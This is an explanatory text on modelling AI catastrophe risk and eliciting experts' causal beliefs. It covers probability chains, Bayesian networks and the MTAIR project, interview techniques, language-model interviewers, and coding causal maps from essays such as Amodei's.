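People may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, and if so, their answer will depend heavily on how many steps the question is split into. Suppose that each of six steps should get 95%, so that the whole chain should get 74%. A cautious person who never goes above 80% will get 0.8⁶, or 26%. If they group the steps into three pairs, each pair should get 90%, and they will get 0.8³, or 51%. If they estimate the conclusion directly, they can say 74%.

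They may also estimate each step without fully assuming that the earlier ones happened. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of six safeguards fails with probability 80% if they are careless and 20% if they are careful. Considered separately, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the correct probability that all six fail is 13%, because it is 26% if developers are careless and close to zero if they are careful. The chain rule gives the right answer only if the person raises the later figures. Once one safeguard has failed, developers are probably careless, so the next fails with probability 68%, rising to 76% after two failures. One commenter on Carlsmith's draft recommended looking for such a common cause and reasoning about it directly.

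Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his 5% as a lower bound, adding a percentage point or two for such scenarios. He doubts that they make up more than half of the total risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

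Engineers use fault trees to represent several routes to the same disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how a fault tree starts from an undesired event, such as damage to the core of a nuclear reactor, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An "and" joins failures that must occur together, and an "or" joins alternative routes, which a chain cannot represent because it contains only "and".

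Carlsmith's main reply, which is fair, is that short arguments have the opposite problem, because they can hide how many things must be true. Someone who puts the conclusion at 30%, and accepts that it requires all six premises, must give them about 82% each on average. If they then find several of the premises doubtful, their 30% was too high. A forecaster in the forum discussion added that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. But the longest chain this forecaster could remember using had four steps.

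Carlsmith also reformulated his argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If long chains had been pushing his estimate down, the shorter version should have produced a higher estimate, but it produced a slightly lower one. The two estimates are inconsistent, since all three premises are true in any future where all six are, but the difference is small enough to ignore. However, this is a weak test of the objection, because Carlsmith was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his answers consistent. Giving the two versions to different people would be more informative.

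A small bias at every step could matter. If the first five of Carlsmith's figures were each 10 percentage points too low, the corrected result would be 12%, and if they were each 10 points too high, it would be 1.8%. A bias too small to notice in a single premise could therefore account for the whole change between his 2021 and 2022 estimates.

Rob Bensinger, the first critic in the discussion, thought a catastrophe would be over 95% likely if developers built an AI that could match top scientists in several fields and was as hard to understand as the models of 2020. Carlsmith's figures imply about 10% once his first two premises are true. Bensinger pointed out that the two estimates assume different things, but the gap is far too large to blame on the number of steps in Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith had predicted that most people who rejected his conclusion would also reject his premises,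 and he seems to be right here.

The arithmetic shows that the result of a long chain is sensitive to mistakes people are likely to make, not that every such result is too low. An interviewer can guard against these mistakes by also asking for the conclusion directly and, if the two answers differ, asking the expert to explain why.

### Bayesian networks, and a graph for A and B

A slowdown does not fit on a chain because it works in two ways at once. The graph below shows the two ways separately, and the rest of the example uses it for both experts.

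```
             +--> M: control methods are adequate ----+
             |                                        |
D: slowdown -+                                        +--> H: catastrophe
             |                                        |
             +--> G: a less careful rival leads ------+
```

Control methods are ways of keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it has bad goals. The slowdown ($D$) affects whether these methods are adequate ($M$), for instance by giving researchers more time. It also affects whether a less careful rival leads ($G$), because rivals outside the agreement may continue at full speed. $M$ and $G$ together determine how likely a catastrophe ($H$) is.

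With only the arrows, this is a causal map. To turn it into a Bayesian network, each expert adds probabilities. A Bayesian network is a causal map without loops in which each factor has a table of probabilities given the factors that point to it. The probability of a catastrophe then follows:

$$P(H \mid D) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(M{=}m \mid D)\; P(G{=}g \mid D)\; P(H \mid M{=}m,\, G{=}g).$$

The sum has four terms, because control methods may or may not be adequate and a less careful rival may or may not lead. For each combination, the expert multiplies the probability that it occurs by the probability that it ends in catastrophe. A and B each do this calculation with and without a slowdown and compare the results. Because the question is causal, the probabilities given $D$ must assume a slowdown with everything else held as it is.

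Each expert has to supply eight probabilities: two for $M$, two for $G$ and four for $H$. $D$ needs none because it is a choice. Without the graph, each expert would have to supply 14, seven with a slowdown and seven without. The graph requires fewer because it leaves out two arrows. There is no arrow from $D$ to $H$, so the slowdown can affect the risk only through control methods and rivals. There is also none between $M$ and $G$, so once an expert knows whether developers have slowed down, finding out that a rival leads should not change her view of control methods.

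Both assumptions are open to challenge. For example, if the best safety researchers left to join a rival, the rival would be more likely to lead and control methods would be less likely to be adequate, even if the developers' decision about slowing down stayed the same. An expert who thinks this is important should add an arrow. But the assumption is at least visible now, and in an ordinary conversation it might never have come up.

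The table for $H$ is probably the most revealing part to fill in. An expert may have strong views about what happens if control methods are inadequate and a careless rival leads, but she may never have considered whether that rival would use adequate methods if they existed. If she has no answer, the interviewer has found one of the gaps we would expect from the experiments on explanation.

The number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs rises quickly as more factors point to the same one. A yes-or-no factor with three such factors pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The network cannot contain loops, although a modeller can represent one by making a separate copy of each factor for each period, so that hurried testing this year affects pressure on rivals next year. These copies multiply the number of probability tables. A network also doesn't represent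 what people value, so it can give the probability of a catastrophe but not how much anyone should sacrifice to avoid it.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to build a much larger network. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, with a year of initial funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and volunteers from elsewhere. They started from Cottier and Shah's diagram and planned first to map the hypotheses and disagreements in more detail, then to collect probabilities from experts so that the model could estimate, for example, how likely a given safety approach was to prevent a catastrophe.

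The team published the map in a series of posts that David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, introduced as preliminary. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), followed in June 2022. The map had these main modules, each with its own diagram:

- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about AI
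- paths to high-level machine intelligence, including progress in hardware
- how quickly capabilities would increase, and whether there would be a sudden jump
- learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces an AI that pursues an objective of its own
- the effect of different kinds of safety research
- the ways in which things could go wrong, from an AI that takes over to people losing control gradually

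The MTAIR researchers built their model in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing and running quantitative models. A user can open a module to see the factors inside it. The program calculates results by the Monte Carlo method, drawing random values for the uncertain inputs many times and recording the results. An arrow in the model means that information about one factor changes the probability of another, whether or not one causes the other. For example, an analogy with evolution may well change someone's forecast for AI, but it does not cause anything to happen. Allowing such arrows lets the model include many more kinds of argument, but nobody can read the effect of a policy directly from the arrows, as A and B want to do with theirs.

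In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Englander said that the team had not yet got to much of the quantitative part or the formal elicitation. Manheim's *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains some of the difficulties. Asking experts when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is not useful if they understand the term differently or reject it. The team therefore wanted to find out how experts understood the field before asking for any probabilities.

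The team used pile sorting, a method borrowed from sociology and anthropology. An interviewer gives the expert cards with terms from AI safety and asks her to group them while explaining her choices. She can add cards for missing terms and copy a card that belongs in several groups. By the time of the post, the team had tried this only on its own members and could summarise the results only through long qualitative discussions.

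They also had trouble deciding who counted as an expert. People who are not already worried about learned optimisation may not know the term well enough to answer questions about it, so the answers would come mainly from people who are worried. Manheim was unsure whether the probabilities would be more useful than the map, or whether even the sorting exercise would teach the team much. In the *Preface* to the thesis on automatic extraction, the author credits the team with showing that AI risk could be modelled formally, but calls the work "arduously manual".

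In 2023, Englander, Sammy Martin and Lonnie Chrisman released a working model with numbers, which they built in Analytica from Carlsmith's six premises rather than from the large MTAIR map. Anyone can open it in a web browser, move six sliders and watch the result change. Users can also load the figures that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for each premise, and choose how much weight to give to general considerations outside the chain of premises, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe.

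The model also lets users express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. As Englander, Martin and Chrisman widened the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's six figures, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%. This was puzzling because it seemed to imply that knowing less about AI lowered the risk.

A smaller example shows what happened. Suppose there are two steps, and someone thinks that the right probability for each is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. The average is 50% for each step, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is only 9%, but their mean is still 25%. A person who has to make a decision should use the mean, so the extra uncertainty has not made the catastrophe any less likely. In general, for two uncertain probabilities $X$ and $Y$,

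$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

The mean of the product stays the same only if the covariance is zero, which it is when the two uncertainties are independent. If the two steps in the example are always both 10% or both 90%, the mean rises to 41%. The interactive model doesn't let users enter such a connection, and its authors admit that the real covariances are probably not zero. They also found that if the chain lists things that must go right for humanity to survive, more uncertainty raises the median risk instead of lowering it. They thought people should be uncertain about which way to write the chain. Other critics have proposed further changes to its structure.

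### Adding a decision, values and time

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions and values added. In the A and B graph, the slowdown would become a decision, and arrows would run from the slowdown and the catastrophe to a new node for how good or bad the result is. Each expert would then have to state how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a year's delay in the benefits of new models. If the catastrophe is $L$ times as bad as the delay, and the two harms simply add up, then slowing down is worthwhile when

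$$P(H \mid \text{no slowdown}) - P(H \mid \text{slowdown}) > \frac{1}{L}.$$

Someone who thinks the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad would need the slowdown to reduce its probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, while someone who sets $L$ at 20 would need a reduction of more than 5 points. Two experts with the same network could therefore give opposite advice, and the diagram would show that they disagreed about values.

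Many experts will dislike putting a number on how bad a catastrophe is, and some think such harms cannot be compared on one scale. An ordinary influence diagram also has a single decision-maker, whereas an agreement to slow down depends on several developers watching one another. Influence diagrams are no better than Bayesian networks at showing loops and timing.

For these, the expert needs a simulation, a set of rules that a computer applies step by step to work out how a situation develops. Epstein's models of epidemics are examples. To build a simulation, the expert has to state the starting conditions, how fast each thing changes and what the change depends on.

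Suppose the leading developers are nine months ahead of a rival when they slow down, and the rival gains three-quarters of a month on them every month. After a year, the lead is gone. Suppose instead that the rival advances mainly by copying the leaders, so that it closes one-twelfth of the remaining gap each month. It still gains three-quarters of a month in the first month, but it gains less each month after that because there is less left to copy. After a year, the leaders are still just over three months ahead. Experts who hold these two views might both say that "rivals would catch up fast", and an arrow from $D$ to $G$ would not show how they differ.

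The drawback of a simulation is that every rule needs a justification. A realistic simulation of AI development could have hundreds of inputs, most of which nobody has measured, and the expert whose beliefs it should represent may be unable to read the code. If the result surprises her, she may not know whether she has learned something or the programmer has misunderstood her. A simulation can include the expert's values only if someone adds a rule for scoring the results.

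The table compares the six forms. The costs are rough guesses for a model about as large as the one for A and B.

| Form | What the expert has to state | What it cannot show | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument map | Reasons, objections and what each one bears on | Strength; the effect of changing a factor | An afternoon |
| Causal map | Factors and the direction of each influence | Strength; timing; values; the net result of opposing effects | An afternoon to a day |
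| Chain of probabilities | The steps to an outcome, and each one's probability given the earlier ones | Loops; alternative routes; most timing; what a policy would change, unless filled in twice | Minutes to fill in, but days or months to choose the steps |
| Bayesian network | Every direct influence, and a probability for every combination of causes | Loops and timing, unless it has a copy for each period; values | Several days, rising steeply with more arrows |
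| Influence diagram | The same as for a network, plus the options and how good or bad each result is | Loops and timing, with the same exception; several people deciding in response to one another | A little more than a network, plus a difficult conversation about values |
| Simulation | Starting conditions, speeds and rules of change | Values, unless someone adds them; reasons for the rules, unless someone documents them | Weeks to months, and a programmer |

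It is sensible for an expert to start with an argument or causal map, because either takes little work and the expert can move to another form later. A and B need to weigh two opposing effects of the same policy, and a Bayesian network is the simplest form that can represent their dispute. They can add values when they reach the decision itself. The network leaves out timing, so if they disagree mainly about how quickly a rival would catch up, they will need at least a small simulation of the race.

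## Interviewing an expert about causes

Nobody has yet checked that the graph for A and B matches what either of them believes. The most direct way to check is to interview them. An interviewer can ask about whatever B's articles leave out. But the questions may suggest the answers, and the finished graph would then partly reflect the interviewer's beliefs.

### A procedure for one expert

1. Agree on the decision and the outcome, and write them at opposite ends of a large sheet of paper. For B, this means writing down which developers would slow down, by how much, what they would do otherwise, and what counts as a catastrophe.
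2. Ask how the decision would affect the outcome, and let the expert talk. Don't show a list, a diagram or an example. Write down each factor in the expert's own words.
3. Take each factor in turn and ask "what leads to that?" and "what would that lead to?" Go on until the answers only repeat what is already on the sheet.
4. Ask how each arrow works. What would happen, step by step, between the cause and the effect? If the expert doesn't know, mark the arrow as unexplained and move on.
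5. Ask what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.
6. Show a list of factors that other experts have named, and ask whether any of them belong on the map.
7. Read the whole map back, including the places where there is no arrow, and let the expert correct it.

The interviewer should note beside each factor whether the expert volunteered it, gave it in reply to a question or picked it from the list. The interviewer can leave questions about probabilities until the expert is happy with the map.

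### What expert B leaves out

Part of an interview with B might go as follows. (It is invented, like B.)

The interviewer asks how a slowdown would affect the chance of a catastrophe. B says the chance could rise, for the usual reason that rivals outside the agreement would keep training and one less careful than today's leaders could take the lead. The interviewer draws an arrow from the slowdown to the careless rival and asks what that would lead to. "Somebody deploys a powerful system without testing it properly," B says, and the interviewer draws a second arrow from the careless rival to the catastrophe.

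The map now contains B's whole public argument, but the interviewer goes back to the slowdown and asks what else it would lead to. B says that safety researchers would get an extra year. The interviewer asks what that would lead to, and B answers, "Some good papers. I don't think it would change much." When the interviewer asks why not, B explains that the failures worth studying will appear in models nobody has trained yet, so researchers would spend most of the year polishing methods they already have.

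B has never mentioned this belief in an article, but B's conclusion depends on it. Someone who agreed with B about rivals but expected a year of research to produce working control methods might well support the slowdown. So the interviewer asks whether B would still oppose the slowdown if the year did produce such methods. "It would be a much closer call," B says.

When reading the map back, the interviewer says that in B's view a slowdown has no effect on control methods. B objects that it has a small effect, which might be larger if researchers could study the newest models during the year. The interviewer therefore keeps the arrow from the slowdown to control methods and adds a note about what might strengthen the effect.

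If the interviewer had asked, "Isn't a year too short for safety research to matter?", B would probably have said yes, and nobody could have told whether B had believed it before hearing the question.

### Open questions before lists

Starting with open questions comes from mental-models interviews, which researchers use to find out what the public believes about a hazard before they write a leaflet or a warning. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Mental Models Interviews*, assume that sound risk communication requires understanding both the risk and what the audience already believes about it. Specialists first draw an influence diagram of the risk. Interviewers then ask members of the audience about the risk, starting with very general questions, and compare the answers with the diagram. The comparison shows what people have left out or misunderstood, and can also reveal beliefs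 the specialists had not thought of.

This needs some changes for B, because there is no agreed diagram of AI risk to use as the right answer. A diagram compiled from other experts can supply the list for step 6, but if B's map leaves out one of its factors, the omission is something to ask about and not necessarily a mistake.

Finding the range of beliefs in a group takes several interviews, and each one adds fewer new concepts than the last. If one person in ten holds a belief and would mention it, the chance that $n$ interviews all miss it is $0.9^n$, which is 35% after 10 interviews, 12% after 20 and 4% after 30. A belief that half the group holds has a 97% chance of coming up in the first five. Twenty or thirty interviews should be enough to find the common beliefs, but in AI strategy an important argument may have only a few defenders, and the interviewer would have to seek them out.

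Advice on whether to ask about every possible link differs with the goal. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a review of how researchers in both fields measure causal beliefs, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) warn that such questions can point out causal paths that people would otherwise have ignored. But they also cite experiments in which people who had to consider every link gave more accurate answers than people who drew a diagram. Asking about every link may therefore improve an expert's view, but it makes it harder to tell what the view was beforehand. Doing the open part of the interview first and marking later additions preserves both the original view and any improvements.

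Some survey designers already work in this order. *Online measurement of mental representation of complex spatial decision problems* compares two ways of asking members of a Dutch household panel how they think about travel decisions. One shows people a set of attributes and benefits at the start. The other, the Causal Network Elicitation Technique, lets them answer in their own words, then guides them in linking attributes to benefits.

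### Following causes and testing arrows

Repeatedly asking "what would that lead to?" is called laddering. *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD* (Korenini, 2012) reports that people have used it most in psychotherapy, consumer research and knowledge acquisition. A market researcher might ask why a customer wants a lighter laptop, then why that matters, until the customer names something they want for its own sake. For B, the questions about effects end in the same way, with whatever makes a catastrophe bad, while the questions about causes end in facts that somebody could check. Korenini describes a computer-assisted version with measures that help the interviewer notice when the conversation is running into trouble.

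Cognitive mapping, which the management scholar Colin Eden developed, joins many such ladders into one map. Pyrko and Dörfler (2018), in *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, trace the approach to the psychologist George Kelly's theory of personal constructs. Kelly thought that people understand things partly through contrasts, and Eden's maps often record a factor together with its alternative. The alternative matters for a phrase like "slow frontier training", because an expert could favor slowing down over carrying on as before but not over stopping. The interviewer can find out which alternative the expert has in mind by asking "rather than what?"

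People also tend to draw too many direct arrows. Ambuehl and colleagues report that when $X$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, participants in experiments often believe that $X$ also affects $Z$ directly. An interviewer can check for this by asking the expert to suppose that the middle factor stays the same. If B says that pressure from rivals causes accidents, the interviewer can ask whether it would still cause them if every developer kept testing thoroughly. If B says no, the arrow from pressure to accidents should go through hurried testing.

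An interviewer may learn very little from an expert's diagram of causes alone. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang in which people learned about three yes-or-no variables over 100 rounds. The participants then stated what they thought would happen if someone changed each variable, and drew a diagram of the causes. Their stated beliefs predicted their later choices well, but their diagrams predicted neither the choices nor the stated beliefs. Experts may be better at drawing what they think about a subject they have studied for years, but an interviewer would be unwise to rely on that.

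When reading the causal map back to the expert, the interviewer should turn each arrow into a question about what would happen. "If developers slowed down and nothing else changed, would control methods be any better a year later?" is better than "Is there an arrow from the slowdown to control methods?", which is only about the drawing. The interviewer should ask about missing arrows in the same way, since the person who drew the map may not have meant to rule out an effect.

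It also matters that the expert is present when the interviewer draws the causal map. In another study that Ambuehl and colleagues discuss, two research assistants turned people's written explanations of inflation into causal maps. Their maps were identical for 51% of the explanations. When one assistant's map contained an indirect effect, the other's was identical only 21% of the time.

### Real decisions and imagined failures

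Experts tend to answer general questions in general terms, and an expert may find it easier to say how she thought about a particular case. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed an interview technique called the *Critical Decision Method* in 1988, in a project with commanders of firefighting crews. The interviewer and the expert choose a real, unusual incident in which the expert had to make a decision, and go over it several times. The expert first tells the story. The two then build a timeline, mark each decision on it, and discuss what the expert noticed, wanted and expected at that point. Finally, the interviewer asks what the expert would have done if some detail had been different.

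The method belongs to the same family as the cognitive task analysis that researchers used with surgeons. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, contrast these methods with the older critical incident technique, which produces an account of what a person did. Cognitive task analysis uses the incident mainly to explore how the person thought.

If B once refused to sign an open letter calling for a pause, the interviewer could ask what B noticed on first reading it, and whether B would have signed if Chinese developers had signed too. The answers might include something B never uses as an argument, such as distrust of the letter's organisers.

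B may never learn whether refusing to sign was right, so the incident shows how B reasons but not whether the reasoning works. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from a US health research agency, says people may be reluctant to take part when someone may scrutinise their performance, and it calls the reliability of such interviews questionable.

Klein is also known for the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. This is a good way to ask step 5. The interviewer tells B: "It is three years from now. Developers did not slow down, and you have come to think that they should have. What happened?" B can explain how this could come about without admitting that it is likely. One plausible answer is that researchers found a reliable control method a few months after a careless developer had deployed a system that needed it.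 This answer brings up the belief about safety research, even if B did not mention it earlier. A premortem does not show how probable each imagined failure is, so a vivid story should not get extra weight on the map.

### What goes wrong

Leading questions will make different experts' maps look alike, with the same factors and often the same wording. Experts who trained together or see the same part of a process will also draw similar maps. The notes on who first mentioned each factor help to separate the two explanations. If the maps stop looking alike without the factors the interviewer introduced, the interviewer probably caused the similarity. Having a second person interview half of the experts is a stronger check.

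A true remark from an interviewer can change an expert's causal map without making it correct. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Burkovskaya and Starkov in which a worker thinks that high salaries lead people to get more education. In reality, intelligence raises both, but the worker hasn't thought of it. Someone then points out that experience goes with higher salaries but not with more education. This doesn't fit the worker's view, because if salaries led to education, anything that raised salaries should go with more education too. The worker concludes that education must raise salaries, which is also wrong. Whether real people reason like this is an open question, but the possibility is a reason for interviewers not to mention facts of their own until the map is finished.

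The expert may also invent reasons on the spot to satisfy the interviewer. These are likely to be different the next time, so one check is to repeat the interview after a week or two without showing the expert the first map. Gros, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive-affective maps (CAMs) as measurement tool*, asked 62 people to draw their thoughts and feelings about a universal basic income twice, between 7 and 24 days apart. Numerical measures of the maps correlated at up to 0.78, but on average only 52% of the concepts came up again in the same or similar form. Gros and colleagues reasonably call this promising for a method that gives people so much freedom, but it also means that it is quite ordinary for half of the factors to change between interviews.

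Answers to fixed questions seem to be more stable. For *HugAgent*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict how a particular person reasons, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) questioned people again after 14 days and kept the answers of 13 of them. These people gave the same answers about 85% of the time on items such as whether a factor makes them more or less favourable to surveillance cameras. When they said how new information would change their views, 86% of their answers were within one point of the earlier ones on a five-point scale, or within two points on a ten-point scale. Two random answers would be that close about half the time.

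None of these people were experts talking about their own subject. Experts have rehearsed their views more often, which should make their maps more stable, though not necessarily more accurate as records of why they hold those views. When a factor from the first map is missing from the second, the interviewer should finish the second interview and then ask about it. An expert who says "yes, of course, I forgot" probably believes the factor belongs there. If she doesn't recognise it, it should come off the map. Changes matter most on the paths that support the conclusion, so the interviewer would check B's belief about safety research first.

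An expert may also be speaking for an employer. The answers then resemble the organisation's press releases, and every arrow on the map supports the same conclusion. The expert can defend the position fluently but can't say what would change it. The interviewer could ask for two maps, one the organisation would publish and one the expert personally believes, and agree beforehand on who will see the second. If the expert refuses, for instance because they own shares in the company, the interviewer should label the map as the organisation's. The map is still useful to anyone negotiating with the organisation, since they will have to deal with that position.

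Finally, a map can be accurate but too large to use. Ten factors form 45 pairs that an arrow could join, and 30 form 435. The map is too large when the expert can no longer explain from memory why it supports the conclusion. Merging factors that the expert always mentions together usually helps. The interviewer can also drop factors that the decision does not affect, unless they change how much the decision would help. Keeping the full version is useful in case a critic asks about something that was merged or dropped.

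### Language models as interviewers

Interviewing every expert in a field takes a lot of time. Language models can hold a conversation, so using them as interviewers could reduce that time. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to a text interview about asking for academic help, with either a person or a language model as the interviewer, and analysed 41 interviews. The model was small and ran on the researchers' own computer, and the two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. Both conditions used the same questions and chat window.

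| | Language model | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Text from the student per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Length of an average answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points in specificity. The model asked more questions partly because of how many follow-ups the researchers allowed. Guven and colleagues also discarded four interviews from the first day, when the model repeated itself and once produced long, irrelevant passages. Human interviewers might have done better face to face. In a smaller comparison with 10 participants, *MimiTalk* (2025) found that the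 human-led interviews brought out more context and the AI-led ones were more systematic.

A longer interview helps only if it contains what the interviewer needs. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), Su, Liu and Hu had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour each, then tried to predict the participants' answers to 25 questions about dilemmas from the transcripts. No part of the interview gave predictions that were reliably better than guessing the most common answer, and follow-up questions that the model adapted to the person were no better than fixed ones. For 85% of the wrong predictions, an auditor found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. This supports choosing at the start which decision to discuss, because an hour of general conversation may never touch on the beliefs that determine it.

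The study closest to a causal interview is by Li and colleagues, whose chatbot asks people about healthcare, surveillance or zoning. As they answer, it builds a network of what they think causes what, and it uses the network to choose follow-up questions about the most important factors and links. After discarding more than half of the participants for quality reasons, Li and colleagues had data from 54 members of the public. When the best language models predicted these people's beliefs from their other answers, they were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate than the people's own retest answers. They were worse at predicting how new information would change someone's view. When GPT-4o was given only the same person's interview about a different topic, its accuracy on beliefs fell from 75% to 59%. These tests of prediction do not show whether the network matched what a person believed.

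An example in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) suggests why an interviewer should check a causal chain with the person who described it. An interviewer asks how surveillance might affect public safety, and the person replies that surveillance can reduce crime by making investigations more transparent. In the example, this answer becomes a chain from transparency to the crime rate to public safety, which leaves out surveillance, the factor the question was about. The person would probably have noticed the omission if someone had read the chain back to them.

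Other work involves either experts or causal beliefs, but not both. In *Data Therapist* (2025), a language model questions specialists to draw out what they know about a dataset. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) describes a system in which one model proposes a causal graph and another checks it, without a human expert. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes that models infer an expert's reasoning from examples of her decisions. That could suit a radiologist with thousands of past scans, but a strategist like B has made few comparable decisions.

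None of these studies tested whether a language model can interview an expert and recover her beliefs about what causes what. The design of *LLMREI* (2025) would make such a test fairly easy to run. In that study, a chatbot interviewed people playing clients whose needs the researchers had written in advance, and two reviewers checked how many of those needs it had found. Researchers could do the same with causes by giving an AI policy specialist a causal map to learn, including a few beliefs to mention only in reply to the right question. They would then count how many of the map's causal links each interviewer recovered and how many it made up. Human interviewers should take the same test, since nobody knows how well they would do either.

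## Extracting a model from texts and transcripts

Many experts will never give an interview like B's, because they are too busy or don't trust the interviewer. But most of them have written essays, testified or appeared on podcasts, and a reader can recover part of their implicit models from these texts and transcripts. The reader can't ask follow-up questions, though. B's articles discuss rivals but not safety research, so someone who had only the articles would have to guess why B thinks a year of research would not make up for the danger from rivals.

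### Coding a text by hand

The usual method comes from *Structure of Decision* (1976), edited by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Axelrod turned the arguments in archival documents into causal maps, which he called cognitive maps. Koçak and colleagues note that management researchers later used such maps to study strategic decisions, and that critics faulted them for leaving out people's emotional reactions.

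A coder reads the text one sentence at a time and, for each claim that one thing influences another, writes down the cause, the effect and a plus or minus sign. "Competition makes developers skimp on testing" becomes competition, minus, testing. "Without inspections, the agreement would collapse" becomes inspections, plus, survival of the agreement. It helps to word every factor as something that can rise or fall.

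The coder then merges factors that mean the same thing. An author who writes "rivalry", "the race" and "competitive pressure" probably has one factor in mind, and keeping all three would split the map into disconnected pieces. The coder can then work out indirect effects by multiplying the signs along a path. If competition reduces testing and testing reduces accidents, the two negative signs multiply to a positive, so competition increases accidents.

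A second coder should repeat the work independently. Suppose that two coders read the same essay and settle on the same ten factors. Each factor could influence nine others, so there are 90 possible arrows. One coder draws 20 and the other draws 18, with 14 in common. They agree about 80 of the 90 possible arrows, or 89%, but on 66 of those they agree only that there is no arrow. Of the 24 arrows that at least one of them drew, both drew just 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by drawing the same numbers of arrows at random:

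$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.89 - 0.67}{1 - 0.67} \approx 0.67,$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement they actually reached. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance. Anyone who reports only the 89% makes the coding look much more reliable than it is.

### An example from Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. In September 2026, he took a position close to expert A's. The opening of his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), includes roughly these claims:

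- Commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, which makes the risks of AI worse.
- Not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast is reckless.
- Addressing the risks fully requires slowing the improvement of AI models, so that risk prevention has time to keep up.
- Progress would still seem fast, and people must use the extra time wisely.

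A coder might turn them into the following arrows:

| Cause | Sign | Effect | Stated or supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentives | + | Race to the bottom | Stated |
| Race to the bottom | + | Risks of AI | Stated |
| Race to the bottom | + | Pace of improvement | Supplied |
| Building AI at all | + | Benefits to humanity | Stated |
| Building AI at all | − | Authoritarian powers' share of AI | Stated |
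| Pace of improvement | − | Time for risk prevention | Stated |
| Time for risk prevention | + | Quality of risk prevention | Supplied |
| Quality of risk prevention | − | Risks of AI | Stated |

The path from the pace of improvement to the risks of AI has two negative arrows and one positive one, so a faster pace means more risk. But the coder supplied one of these arrows. Amodei says people must use the extra time wisely, without predicting that they will. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he thinks a slower pace would let companies put more resources into alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. That makes the supplied arrow more plausible, though a company could also use the time to work on products.

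The other arrow the coder supplied may be wrong, because a race to the bottom could mean either that developers hurry or that they spend less on safety without going any faster. The coder added the arrow because it connects two parts of the map, which is a poor reason to think Amodei believes it.

Amodei says that not building AI at all would give authoritarian powers a larger share of it. A coder in a hurry might also merge "not building AI" with "building AI slowly", since they look like two points on one scale. The map would then wrongly attribute to him the claim that a slower pace has this effect, which is much the same as B's argument *against* a slowdown.

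So the coder needs some premise to explain why a slowdown would not have the same effect. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Amodei's concerns need not endanger the West's lead because China is too far behind. That would explain it, but the premise is Alberto's. Amodei could be relying on China to slow down too, since his plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Someone who relies on China being behind can still support a slowdown if talks with China fail, unlike someone who relies on the talks.

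Critics may also attribute a premise to an author that other parts of the text contradict. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei wants independent evaluators inside the companies and government involvement where necessary. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and a reader of Karpf might conclude that Amodei assumes it can. A coder should therefore read Amodei's whole essay before adding that premise.

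An author's later writing sometimes confirms an unstated premise. The argument for a slowdown assumes that the size of the risks depends on what developers do, since otherwise slowing down could only postpone a catastrophe. The paragraphs above leave this premise out, so a coder would have had to supply it. Amodei stated it in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He described this as a conclusion he had reached long before, so it probably isn't a reply to critics of the first essay.

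Like any causal map, this one leaves out values. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a slowdown could delay those cures, and he must think the added safety is worth the delay.

### Coding hundreds of podcast interviews

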